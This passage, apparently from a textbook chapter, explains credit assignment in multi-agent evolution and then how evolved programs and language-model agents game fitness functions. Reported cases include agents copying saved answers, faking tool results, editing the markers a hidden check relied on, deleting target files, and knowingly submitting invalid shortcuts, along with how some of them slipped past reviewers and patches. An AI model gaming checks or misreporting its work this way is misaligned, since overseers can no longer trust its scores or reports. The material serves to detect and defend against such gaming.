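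A selfish score that ignores the other agents has infinite learnability, but it may not be aligned with the system's goal. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert report that alignment and learnability usually conflict, and that in general no set of local objectives can be aligned and also have infinite learnability for every agent.

### The difference evaluation

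The difference evaluation is a compromise. It scores an agent by comparing what the system achieved with what it would have achieved without that agent:

*D*ᵢ(*z*) = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

Here *z*₋ᵢ is everything that agent *i* does not affect, and *c*ᵢ is a constant that replaces the agent's part. The constant often represents the agent's absence, but it can be a standard action.

It takes one step to show that *D* is aligned. If *z* and *z*′ differ only in agent *i*'s part, then *z*₋ᵢ is the same in both, so the subtracted term is the same too. It cancels when we compare the two scores:

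*D*ᵢ(*z*) − *D*ᵢ(*z*′) = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*′)

For any choice of *c*ᵢ, a change that agent *i* makes by itself therefore changes *D* and *G* by the same amount.

The subtraction also removes noise. If another agent's work adds 5 to *G* whether or not agent *i* is there, it adds 5 to both terms and has no effect on *D*. All the noise cancels when agents' contributions simply add up, but some may remain when they interact. For example, if a job needs two robots, removing either one reduces *G* to zero whatever the other does, so nothing cancels and *D* is no easier to learn from than *G*.

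An example with two rovers shows how the scores differ. Both rovers are at a site worth 10, and one could move to a site worth 6. Each site counts once, however many rovers visit it.

| Score for the rover that moves | Both at the first site | After it moves | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: value of the site it visits | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Global: value of all sites visited | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Difference: global score minus the score without it | 10 − 10 = 0 | 16 − 10 = 6 | +6 |

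The selfish score penalises a move that helps the team, while the global score and the difference evaluation both reward it. Now suppose that during the same trial a third rover leaves another site, worth 8, for empty ground. The global score falls from 18 to 16, so the good move looks like a mistake, but the difference evaluation still rises from 0 to 6.

The difference evaluation gives agents no credit for duplicated work, so they can divide up a task without the designer assigning roles. It doesn't specify where a rover should go or how it should get there.

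The choice of constant affects the noise but not the alignment. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, the best term to subtract is the average of *G* over the actions the agent might have taken. They tested this with 100 agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, aiming to make the devices' errors cancel out. Agents scored against the average did best, while agents scored by *G* struggled to learn. But calculating the average can take a lot of computation, so a fixed constant is often more practical.

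### Why a fair share may not be aligned

Dividing *G* among the agents seems like a natural alternative. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested it in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), using a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only when it isn't crowded. Each week, 168 agents picked one of seven nights each. A night with *x* visitors was worth *x*e^(−*x*/6), which is highest when six people come, and *G* was the sum over the seven nights. The agents adapted by reinforcement learning instead of evolution, but they still needed a local objective.

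Wolpert and colleagues compared rewarding agents with *G*, with the difference evaluation, and with an equal share of the night's value for everyone who came. The equal shares add up to *G*, so any change that improves every agent's score also improves *G*. This does not guarantee alignment, because most changes help some agents and hurt others.

Suppose that the agents have spread out evenly, with 24 on each night. If one agent switches nights, it leaves 23 people behind and makes 25 on the new night. *G* rises slightly, by 0.006, because uneven crowding does less damage than even crowding. The agent's equal share falls from 0.018 to 0.016, so it has a reason to stay put. Its difference evaluation rises from −0.058 to −0.052, exactly matching the gain in *G*. (Both values are negative because the agent makes either night worse by turning up.)

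In a typical run, the agents with equal shares were spread evenly after 2,000 weeks, and *G* averaged 3.25. It averaged 6.01 when every agent's objective was *G*, and 13.05, close to the maximum, with the difference evaluation. The agents scored by *G* eventually reached the maximum too, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the agents scored by the difference evaluation. In a variant where only one night had any value, they took five times as long.

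### The rover experiments

*Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) applied the difference evaluation to evolution. Its simulated rovers observed points of interest on a plane. An observation was worth the point's value divided by the squared distance to the rover, and *G* counted only the nearest rover's observation of each point at each moment.

Every rover evolved its own population of ten neural networks. At the start of a trial, the rover took its best network (or, a tenth of the time, a random one), mutated it, and used it for 15 steps. It then scored the mutated network, added it to the population, and deleted the worst network. The method was deliberately simple, so that differences in performance would come from the fitness function.

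Agogino and Tumer compared *G*, *D* and a selfish score that counted everything the rover itself observed. They used three settings:

- Ten rovers started near the centre of a fixed map. On one side was a point worth 10. On the other were another point worth 10 and a grid of 15 points worth 3 each.
- The second setting was similar, but each observation reduced a point's value.
- Thirty rovers faced 30 points whose positions and values changed at random in every trial, so a rover couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

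The difference evaluation gave the best results in all three settings. On the fixed map, the selfish rovers at first improved faster than those scored by *G*, but then stopped improving and fell behind. When observations used up a point's value, the rovers scored by *G* had only begun to improve by the end of the 5,000 trials. On the changing maps, the selfish rovers did especially badly because they crowded around the most valuable point nearby and left others unobserved.

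Agogino and Tumer report that *D* performed more than 200 per cent better than *G* on a fixed map and up to 600 per cent better on the changing maps. The paper describes the fixed-map gains as gains "over random rovers", meaning that it compares how much each method improved on random behaviour. The 600 per cent figure must have a similar basis, because the learning curves for the changing maps all lie between 1,100 and 1,450, and no score in that range is more than about a third higher than another. Suppose random rovers score 1,150, rovers scored by *G* reach 1,180, and rovers scored by *D* reach 1,360. The improvements are 30 and 210, so *D*'s improvement is 600 per cent larger, but the team collects only about 15 per cent more information.

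The size of the gap also depends on when the experiment stops. Some of the rovers scored by *G* were still improving when it stopped, and in the bar problem agents scored by *G* eventually caught up. The rover results therefore show that *D* helps evolution make progress sooner, but they are weaker evidence of how good the final teams could become.

In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) later added faulty sensors and motors and limited the rovers' communication. They report gains of up to 400 per cent over *G*, with larger gains on harder versions of the problem.

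In *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Colby and Tumer (2012) tested teams of 10 to 100 agents on a rover task and on a task where agents had to spread out as far as possible. Using *D* instead of *G* improved performance by up to 50 per cent. The improvement rose to as much as 75 per cent when half of an agent's fitness came from its contribution to its current team and half from how much it improved the best team found so far, called the hall of fame. This gave a good agent some protection from bad teammates. However, the learning curves are plotted by generation, and testing each agent in the hall-of-fame team takes extra trials, so some of the additional gain may come from extra computing.

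The spreading task also shows that removing an agent isn't always the right comparison. *G* was the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour. Removing an agent usually gives the others more room, so Colby and Tumer considered removal a poor basis for fitness and instead replaced the agent with an imaginary one at a fixed distance from its neighbours.

Even a small shortcut in the formula can break the alignment. The 2004 paper also prints a shortened version of *D* that credits the nearest rover with the whole value of its observation. Colby and Tumer's version subtracts what the second-nearest rover would have observed, as the definition requires. If a rover moves closer to a point than another rover and improves the observation from 9 to 10, it contributes 1, but the shortened formula credits it with 10. The rover could then increase its reward by leaving a point worth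 4 that no other rover was observing, although the team would lose 3 overall.

### Selecting individuals or teams

Another way to align agents is to keep the same measure of success but select whole groups instead of individuals. Poultry breeders, for example, can select either hens or cages. Suppose four peaceful hens in one cage lay 250 eggs each, while in another cage a bully lays 280 and her three injured cagemates lay 150 each. A breeder who selects the best hen gets the bully, even though she reduces her cage's output. Selecting the best cage gets the peaceful hens, who lay 1,000 eggs in total compared with 730 in the bully's cage.

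Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a breeding experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed each family of hens with the same father in a shared cage, and selected or rejected the family as a whole. The results changed greatly between the second and sixth generations:

| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
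| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive, since survival doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. By the sixth generation, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens kept alone (9.1 per cent), which had no cagemates to injure them. Muir suggested that breeders might no longer need to trim the birds' beaks.

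The experiment shows that selecting whole groups can improve survival quickly, with most of the gain made by the third generation. It doesn't directly measure the harm done by selecting individuals, because the comparison line was unselected. The cagemates were also sisters or half-sisters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selecting groups from that of keeping relatives together.

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied these two factors separately. Ten simulated robots, each 2 cm wide, collected tokens in an arena 50 cm across. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two robots. Some teams consisted of ten clones, and others of ten robots with different genes. For each kind of team, they tested both selecting the best individuals and selecting the best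 teams. They evolved 100 teams for 300 generations and repeated every experiment 20 times.

| Task | Clones, either kind of selection | Mixed team, individual selection | Mixed team, team selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small tokens, one point each to the robot that collects it | Good | Best | Worst |
| Four large tokens, one point each to all ten robots | Best | Lower | Lower |
| Both kinds of token | Best | Lower, collecting mainly small tokens | Lower |

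Mixed teams won the first task because they tried ten times as many sets of genes. When Waibel and colleagues gave clones and mixed teams the same amount of testing, the mixed teams' advantage disappeared. Team selection did badly with mixed teams because a robot could be better or worse than its team, which is another form of the low learnability of *G*.

For clones, selecting the best individuals worked as well as selecting the best teams. In this experiment, a team's chance of reproducing was the sum of its members' chances, and all members carried the same genes, so a clone that did well at its teammates' expense did not make its genes more likely to be passed on.

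In the third task, cooperating put a robot at a disadvantage relative to its teammates. Bringing home a large token added ten points to the team's total, but every robot received one point, including those that had not helped. A small token added only one point, which went entirely to the robot that collected it. Robots therefore got ahead of their teammates by collecting small tokens, and individual selection in mixed teams favoured this behaviour.

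Waibel and colleagues confirmed this by changing the rule partway through a run. For 300 generations, each large token gave five points to each of the two robots that carried it, and mixed teams under individual selection collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. When the ten points were then split equally among the whole team, cooperation collapsed, and by generation 500 the robots preferred small tokens. Selection continued to favour robots that outscored their teammates, even as team fitness and the average robot's own fitness fell.

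The difference evaluation would have favoured cooperation here. If two robots carry a large token that would be left behind if either were absent, each gets credit for all ten points, while a bystander gets none. These credits add up to more than *G*, but that doesn't affect alignment. In the bar problem, the equal shares added up to exactly *G* and still weren't aligned.

Waibel and colleagues recommend clones when a designer doesn't know how much cooperation a task requires. But clones have less variety, and the tasks they tested didn't reward specialising. A team that needs a scout and a carrier might do better with different genes, or with clones that can take on different roles. The study also left out teams of partly related robots, which might combine variety with a tendency to cooperate.

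### Limits of the difference evaluation

Calculating *D* exactly requires the formula for *G* and a record of what every agent did. Both are usually easy to get in a simulator, but a rover on a planet may have only its own position and whatever the others transmit.

Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016), in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, let each agent estimate *D* for itself. A central system broadcast the current value of *G*, and each agent learned to predict *G* from its own situation and action. The agent then subtracted its prediction for a default action from the actual *G*. With ten rovers, this estimate achieved 88 per cent of the performance of the exact *D* and beat *G* by about 23 per cent. With 100 rovers, it achieved 79 per cent and beat *G* by 49 per cent. In a bar problem with 1,000 agents, the estimate took longer than the exact *D* but eventually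 performed almost as well.

The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be aligned. When Colby and colleagues tried a random action in each of a million random situations, the estimate correctly indicated whether *G* would rise or fall in 94 per cent of cases with ten rovers and 78 per cent with 100. It's also unclear why the method reduces noise as much as it seems to. The prediction for the default action uses no information about what the other agents are doing at that moment, so at best it can follow slow changes in their behaviour.

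The version that Agogino and Tumer calculated from full information was an approximation too. Their rovers could sense one another, so if one had been absent, the others might have taken different routes. The calculation removes a rover from the record of the trial but leaves the other routes unchanged, whereas the proof of alignment requires removing everything the agent influenced. Wolpert and colleagues made a similar approximation in the bar problem, where it did little harm because each agent had only a small effect on the others.

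Alignment also covers only changes by one agent at a time, as Wolpert and colleagues note. In the two-rover example, either rover can raise *G* from 10 to 16 by moving to the second site, but if both move at once, *G* falls to 6. Such conflicts are common in evolution because every rover may be testing a mutation in the same trial.

A team can also get stuck when only a joint change would help. Suppose that each site needs two rovers, and a pair earns 10 at the first site or 16 at the second. If both are at the first site and one moves alone, *G* drops to zero. That rover's *D* also drops to zero, so the team stays at the first site. In Tumer and Wolpert's terms, the system can be at a maximum in every single agent's direction without being at a maximum overall.

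One response is to score each agent by its best result with several sets of teammates, so that a few bad partners don't eliminate a promising behaviour. Colby and Tumer combined this "leniency" with *D*, starting with ten sets of teammates and gradually reducing the number. Leniency made almost no difference for teams of ten agents in the spreading task but helped more as teams grew. It makes an agent more likely to meet the right partner, but another agent still has to make the matching change.

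Finally, *D* inherits every error in *G*, since it rewards whatever *G* rewards. In the bar problem, the agents nearly maximized *G* by putting six people on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Anyone who cared about the 132 people in the overcrowded bar would want a different *G*.

### Credit among language-model agents

In a team of language-model agents, one might write a plan, another carry it out, and a third check the answer. If every agent's reward depends only on the final answer, an agent can contribute nothing and still get credit for its teammates' work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites this free-riding as a reason to estimate how the team would have done without each agent's contribution, but notes that simple ways of doing so take too much computation when agents generate long texts.

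Several recent methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the team, taken over every possible joining order. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) combines this rule with negotiation to redistribute rewards among self-interested agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley-based credit in training. An exact calculation requires the value of every possible subset of the team, about 1,000 subsets for ten agents and a million for 20.

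The Shapley value divides credit fairly by a reasonable standard, but it isn't always aligned with *G*. It gives two rovers at the same 10-point site 5 points each, because whichever arrives first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. If one moved to an empty site worth 4, its share would fall from 5 to 4 while *G* rose from 10 to 14. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) argues that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost nothing under the Shapley value, but that is true of the difference evaluation instead.

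In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message in a run of agents that communicate through text, then run the rest again. The designer can do this at any point in the run if the record contains everything the agents read, but cannot replay a run of rovers in the field this way. Rerunning includes the effects on later agents, which deleting a rover from a record leaves out.

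The C3 method samples several alternative messages at one point in a run, continues the run several times from each, and averages the rewards for each message. A message's credit is its average minus the average for the alternatives. Suppose the messages are four possible plans, which lead to a correct answer in 75, 50, 50 and 25 per cent of continuations. The first plan's credit is 0.75 minus the average of the other three, or about +0.33, and the last plan's is about −0.33. This is close to Tumer and Wolpert's proposal to compare an action with the average of what the agent might have done.

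Other methods delete an agent's message and compare the results with and without it. Chen and colleagues object that this measures the value of having the agent there at all, and that a missing message can leave the later agents in an unusual situation. They acknowledge that deletion doesn't change the ranking of alternative messages at the same point, since it subtracts the same amount from each. (For the same reason, *D* is aligned whatever constant the designer chooses.) But the amount subtracted differs between points in a run, which matters when comparing one agent's contribution with another's.

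Chen and colleagues tested C3 on pairs of agents in which one wrote a plan and the other solved a mathematics problem. With four continuations per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 new continuations. This was close to the highest correlation that could be expected, because rankings from two different sets of 16 had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. For a separate model trained to predict each message's value, the correlation was 0.29.

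They then used the credit to train the agents by reinforcement learning. On one set of mathematics problems, the pair trained with C3 solved 82.8 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent when every message in a run got the same score and 69.3 per cent with credit from a predictive model. On two other sets, where all three methods scored above 92 per cent, C3 was at most 0.2 percentage points better than the shared score. The same kind of credit could serve as a fitness score in evolution, for example to choose between versions of one agent's instructions.

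The method is exact, apart from sampling noise, only if the record is complete. Restoring the text won't undo an email that an agent has sent or a change it has made to a database. Chen and colleagues therefore want systems to record tool results, memory and decisions about which agent acts next, or to resample any random component. They offer no guarantee if something relevant remains hidden.

Longer chains are also a problem. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's alternatives hardly differed in value by the time nine others had worked on the problem, although noise also roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains. More continuations would measure those differences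 more precisely, but selection would still have very little to act on.

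## Checking whether agents are gaming the fitness function

However a designer divides credit among agents, a high score is only evidence of success, so someone has to check it. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them, and its fitness function counts the tests that a repaired program passes. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

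A designer can check a high score in five steps, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Compare it with earlier scores and with any known limit.
2. Watch what the candidate does, especially if it is much simpler than the task seems to require.
3. Test conditions that every correct answer must meet.
4. Score the candidate on cases that played no part in selection.
5. Have a person or program outside the selection loop inspect it.

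### Sudden jumps and impossible scores

In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, although their code was still obviously broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the fitness function gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing.

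The jump showed that something was wrong but not which program had caused it, because programs that had deleted nothing also got full marks. Testing each candidate in its own fresh environment prevents one program's changes from affecting another's score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent with an evaluator that ran each submitted patch in a separate environment, so changes the agent had made to its own workspace could not affect the tests.

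Some scores are impossibly high, and a short calculation can rule them out. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used language-model agents to evolve programs that pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The score is the sum of the radii. The best human result is 2.634, but some runs recorded scores above 10 billion. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. Under that limit, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal, which gives √(26/π), or about 2.88.

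Gaming doesn't always produce a jump in fitness. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write machine-learning programs. On difficult tasks, the reward quickly levelled off at a very low value. When the researchers examined individual cases, they found programs that shuffled the sample answers supplied with the task and submitted them as a solution.

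### Simple solutions and strange behaviour

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. A network encountered each object several times, with rewards for eating food and punishments for eating poison. Every generation, the researchers changed which objects were edible so that evolution could not build in the answers. Even so, some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected.

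The objects had alternated between food and poison throughout, so a network could always choose correctly by eating after poison and abstaining after food. This rule does no better than chance when the order is random, so the researchers fixed the problem by randomising it.

A simple solution can be a good one, so simplicity is only a reason to look more closely. Watching a robot is often enough to catch gaming, as it was with the falling towers, but programs are harder to watch. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. The evolved programs could exceed 1,000 lines, and the mathematicians mostly looked at the score chart, the mathematical objects the programs constructed, and pictures of those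 objects.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for checking the work itself. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compared 552 pairs of runs, in which one run had an instruction to keep the solution valid and the other did not. The instruction reduced the share of runs that gamed the task only from 61 to 56 per cent. It had more effect on how agents described their work. Among pairs in which both runs gamed the task, the instruction raised the share of agents that explicitly recognised the shortcut as invalid but still submitted it from 9.7 to 26.5 per cent.

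### Conditions that every correct answer must meet

A sorted list must contain exactly the numbers in the original list. A test for this invariant would have rejected GenProg's empty list.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports two failures that showed the researchers the value of invariants. A language model keeps intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. This store, the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which entries to discard. The researchers evolved policies and scored them by how well the model still answered questions.

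Two policies scored 95.6, the same as the model with its full cache, because they had kept every cache entry. A mutation had removed the last few characters of a line that selected the best entries, and the evaluator did not check the length of the result. When the researchers corrected the policies and tested them with 88 per cent of the cache discarded, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 69.2 for an existing method, ChunkKV.

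The evaluator now checks that a policy of this kind returns exactly as many entries as the memory budget allows, with no duplicates and no positions outside the prompt. If a policy fails this check, the evaluator marks it invalid and gives it no score.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues looked for similar failures in 600 evolutionary runs on five tasks. In one task, a program had to schedule 300 transactions. The best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best program that the same language model wrote without evolution, but it had scheduled only three of the 300. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. They found no such failures in the two mathematical tasks, where the evaluators already checked the output.

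Counting completed work doesn't catch every way of gaming the fitness function. In a task about sending data cheaply across a network, some programs delivered all the data but gave the simulator false information about the network, which it used to calculate the price. Rerunning the programs produced the same false price. The researchers found the problem only by comparing the network in each program's plan with the one it was given.

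### Scoring on other cases

Some agents score well because they have seen the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that found saved results from earlier tests in their workspace and copied the expected answers. They scored 100 per cent on 47 cases of contract analysis, but the same skill scored 68.1 per cent in a clean workspace without file access. Across six sets of tests, the runs with copied answers all scored 100 per cent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

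Held-out tests can also show that an improvement is real. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved one of its coding agents on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues then tested this agent on Polyglot, which had not been used to evolve it. The agent solved 28.9 per cent of the problems, about twice as many as the original agent and almost as many as the one that had evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, 4.5 percentage points more than the original.

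Held-out cases stop being a fair test once they influence which agent the designer keeps. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) therefore choose their final agent using only the cases from the search, and use the held-out cases only to report its performance. Scores on the cases used for selection can mislead. In the density-functional search, the formula with the lowest error on those cases did worse than the starting formula on new ones.

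But a held-out test catches only agents that have adapted to particular cases. If the scoring rule itself is wrong, new cases won't expose the problem. GenProg's program that returns an empty list would pass any number of new sorting tests, and a policy that keeps the whole cache scores well on any prompt.

### How one exploit takes over a population

Selection copies an exploit for the same reason that it copies a discovery, and usually faster. Suppose one program in a population of 20 has an advantage, and the algorithm draws parents by the roulette-wheel rule. Without mutation, its expected share of the population grows like this:

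| Generation | Exploit that scores five times as high as the rest | Genuine improvement of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 57% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 87% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 97% | 5.8% |

After four generations, almost every parent carries the exploit. Later mutations mostly produce variants of it, and the search makes little further progress on the task. In the worst of Oved and colleagues' scheduling runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score that exploit produces.

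Under selection by rank, the size of an exploit's lead doesn't matter, but the exploit still has an advantage. Ishibashi and colleagues divide their population into five "islands" that evolve separately. Each island holds at most five programs and draws 70 per cent of its parents from the top fifth, which is a single program. An exploit that ranks first therefore becomes the parent of 70 per cent of the island's new programs. After every 50 programs, the system copies each island's best programs to neighbouring islands.

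An exploit can also displace a real discovery. In a later run by Poudel and colleagues, the best policy at iteration 1,073 scored 90.7 and combined the same three signals as the best policy they had found elsewhere. By iteration 1,264, it had been replaced by an exploit that kept the whole cache and scored 95.6. The search did not retain the earlier policy, so the researchers had to go back through the run to report it.

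Choosing the best of many runs also favours exploits. Three of Oved and colleagues' 120 scheduling runs ended with an exploit as their best program. At that rate, a batch of 40 runs has about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one, and a designer who picks the highest-scoring program will pick an exploit.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use experiment

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its agents' tool use. When the input became very long, the language model inside the agent sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, without calling the tool. In one case, the fake result listed six software tests as passed, although the agent had run none of them.

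Each agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use. If it avoided this completely, it could earn up to one more point for using real tools in every call to the language model. Without the second point, an agent could have got full marks by never using tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

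To detect faked tool use, the system added special markers to the agent's records whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers, since finding one there would mean that the model was imitating a tool. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents modified their own code.

Over 150 iterations, one line of agents learned to log tool use more accurately and to remove invented results from the text. The best agent in that line scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. The check detected nothing because the agent had altered the records it relied on, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone.

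The researchers report that gaming was more frequent when they did not hide the checking functions, but they give no figures. Hiding the functions was not enough, because the agent could still get a perfect score by editing the evidence that the functions checked. A record of tool calls kept outside the agent's code would have been harder to alter.

Hiding information from agents also makes it harder for them to find out why they failed. For this reason, *Evo-Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models can improve the code around other agents, lets the models see expected answers and validation scores. It keeps the model that edits the code and the agent that takes the tests in separate environments to try to stop the answers from leaking.

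### Reviewing candidates and evaluators

A reviewer can inspect the evaluator before the search begins. AlphaEvolve's users can test their setup on a small scale, while a separate language-model agent looks for known weaknesses in the scoring. Bäuerle and colleagues report that this critique identified common problems, but gaming was still common afterwards. One mathematician said that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Users commonly ran a short experiment, corrected the scoring, and started again before committing to a run of several days. The study has no comparison group without the critique, and the researchers acknowledge that evidence of the critique's effectiveness is limited.

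A second option is to inspect each program before running it. During the training described in *Frontis-MA1*, a language model checks the code for gaming. If it detects any, the system gives the program a reward of −0.5 without running it. This saves computing time and stops a harmful program before it can delete anything. But if the model rejects a program by mistake, nobody finds out what the program would have done. The paper doesn't report how much gaming this check prevented.

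Ishibashi and colleagues put the review after scoring but before breeding. An independent agent reads each candidate's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged candidates cannot become parents. The table shows results for two language models on the circle-packing task. All runs had the same token budget, and every figure except the best score is an average over two runs.

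| Model that wrote the programs | Review | Programs tested | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger (GPT-5.2-Codex) | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger (GPT-5.2-Codex) | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| Weaker (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the reviewer flagged 16.6 per cent of the stronger model's programs and still none of the weaker model's.

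Review kept the impossible scores out of the breeding population, but it did not improve the best valid result. In the runs without review, the researchers ignored scores above 3 afterwards, and the stronger model did just as well. The searches with review also tested fewer programs. Excluding scores above a limit was enough here because the impossible scores were extreme, but it wouldn't catch an exploit that scored 2.7, and many tasks have no known limit.

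Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from two models on one task that more capable models game the evaluator more often. Oved and colleagues found three scheduling exploits in 120 runs using GPT-5-mini and none in 118 using Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they didn't design this comparison to measure the effect of capability.

### Telling a discovery from an exploit

A reviewer who rejects every strange result will also reject valid ones that only look like mistakes. When AlphaGo played Move 37, some Go players thought the person placing its stones had put one in the wrong place, according to an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. Dharna and colleagues also mention experiments proposed by automated systems that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

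Researchers can't use the score to tell agents that game the fitness function from those that find creative solutions, since both score well. In practice, they have separated them by measuring the intended goal in another way. AlphaGo won the game under the normal rules, and the scheduling program failed as soon as somebody counted its transactions, regardless of how strange their behavior looked.

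In mathematics, it can take longer to tell whether a program has solved the problem or gamed the fitness function. AlphaEvolve's users checked whether gains were larger than chance or rounding error could explain. They sometimes let a search continue to see whether a simpler version of a solution would emerge. They also tried to work out the idea behind a promising program so that they could apply it to other problems.

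There is little evidence on how often reviewers reject honest candidates. Ishibashi and colleagues report how many programs their reviewer flagged, but not how many of those were honest. It flagged none of the weaker model's roughly 376 programs, and so raised no false alarms there. That is encouraging, but the same model wrote and reviewed those programs, and a stronger model may produce more solutions that look suspicious. *RH-Detect* (2026) collects 92,761 examples from eleven datasets for testing methods of detecting gaming, and could help supply the missing error rates.

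Even a fairly accurate reviewer can reject many legitimate programs. Suppose 80 of 1,000 programs are exploits, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the legitimate programs. It flags 72 exploits and 46 legitimate programs, so 39 per cent of the rejected programs are legitimate. If the reviewer is more likely to flag unusual code, those 46 will include a disproportionate share of the original ideas. The designer can limit the loss by storing flagged programs instead of deleting them, and examining the best ones by hand.

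A narrower rule for penalising agents also helps. *Evo-Bench* sets an agent's score to zero only after confirming that protected material reached it. The benchmark allows web access because some of its tasks require searching, and it does not penalise failed attempts to find the answers.

The evaluator can also fail a good solution. In the training described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, judges therefore checked whether hidden tests relied on assumptions the task never stated. They also looked for nearly identical patches with different grades.

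### Why patching may not end the problem

Patching loopholes sometimes works. When researchers limited the processor time that GenProg's programs could use, it evolved programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. The researchers closed this loophole and the others one by one, and GenProg eventually produced real repairs. But the physicists who patched their carbon model gave up after the second impossible result.

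Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and had to change his approach twice while trying to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

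Ofria then made the test inputs match those in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

A reviewer that decides which agents breed could also favour the exploits it misses. If it catches nine kinds of exploit and misses a tenth, agents that use the tenth face less competition. Each patch therefore removes the exploit that prompted it and also changes what selection favours.

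A language model can also get around a patch in ways the patch's designer would never think to test. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but one user found that it had created a new type of list that defined "length" differently. A simple length check, like the one the cache policies needed, could accept such a list unless the evaluator first converted it to an ordinary one.

Some patches fail because nothing enforces them. Poudel and colleagues marked the part of their program that evolution could change, and the code that selected the cache entries was outside it. But the evolutionary software ignored the markers, and its default instructions to the language model didn't mention them. The exploit that displaced their three-signal policy changed this selection code. They propose making the software reject any edit outside the marked section.

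A designer can also keep one check out of selection, so that the population cannot adapt to it. Oved and colleagues' count of scheduled transactions was such a check, because they applied it after the runs had finished. By then the search has already used all its tokens, which in their study came to between 108 and 309 million for each set of 40 runs.

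## Making evolved agents reliable outside the conditions they evolved in

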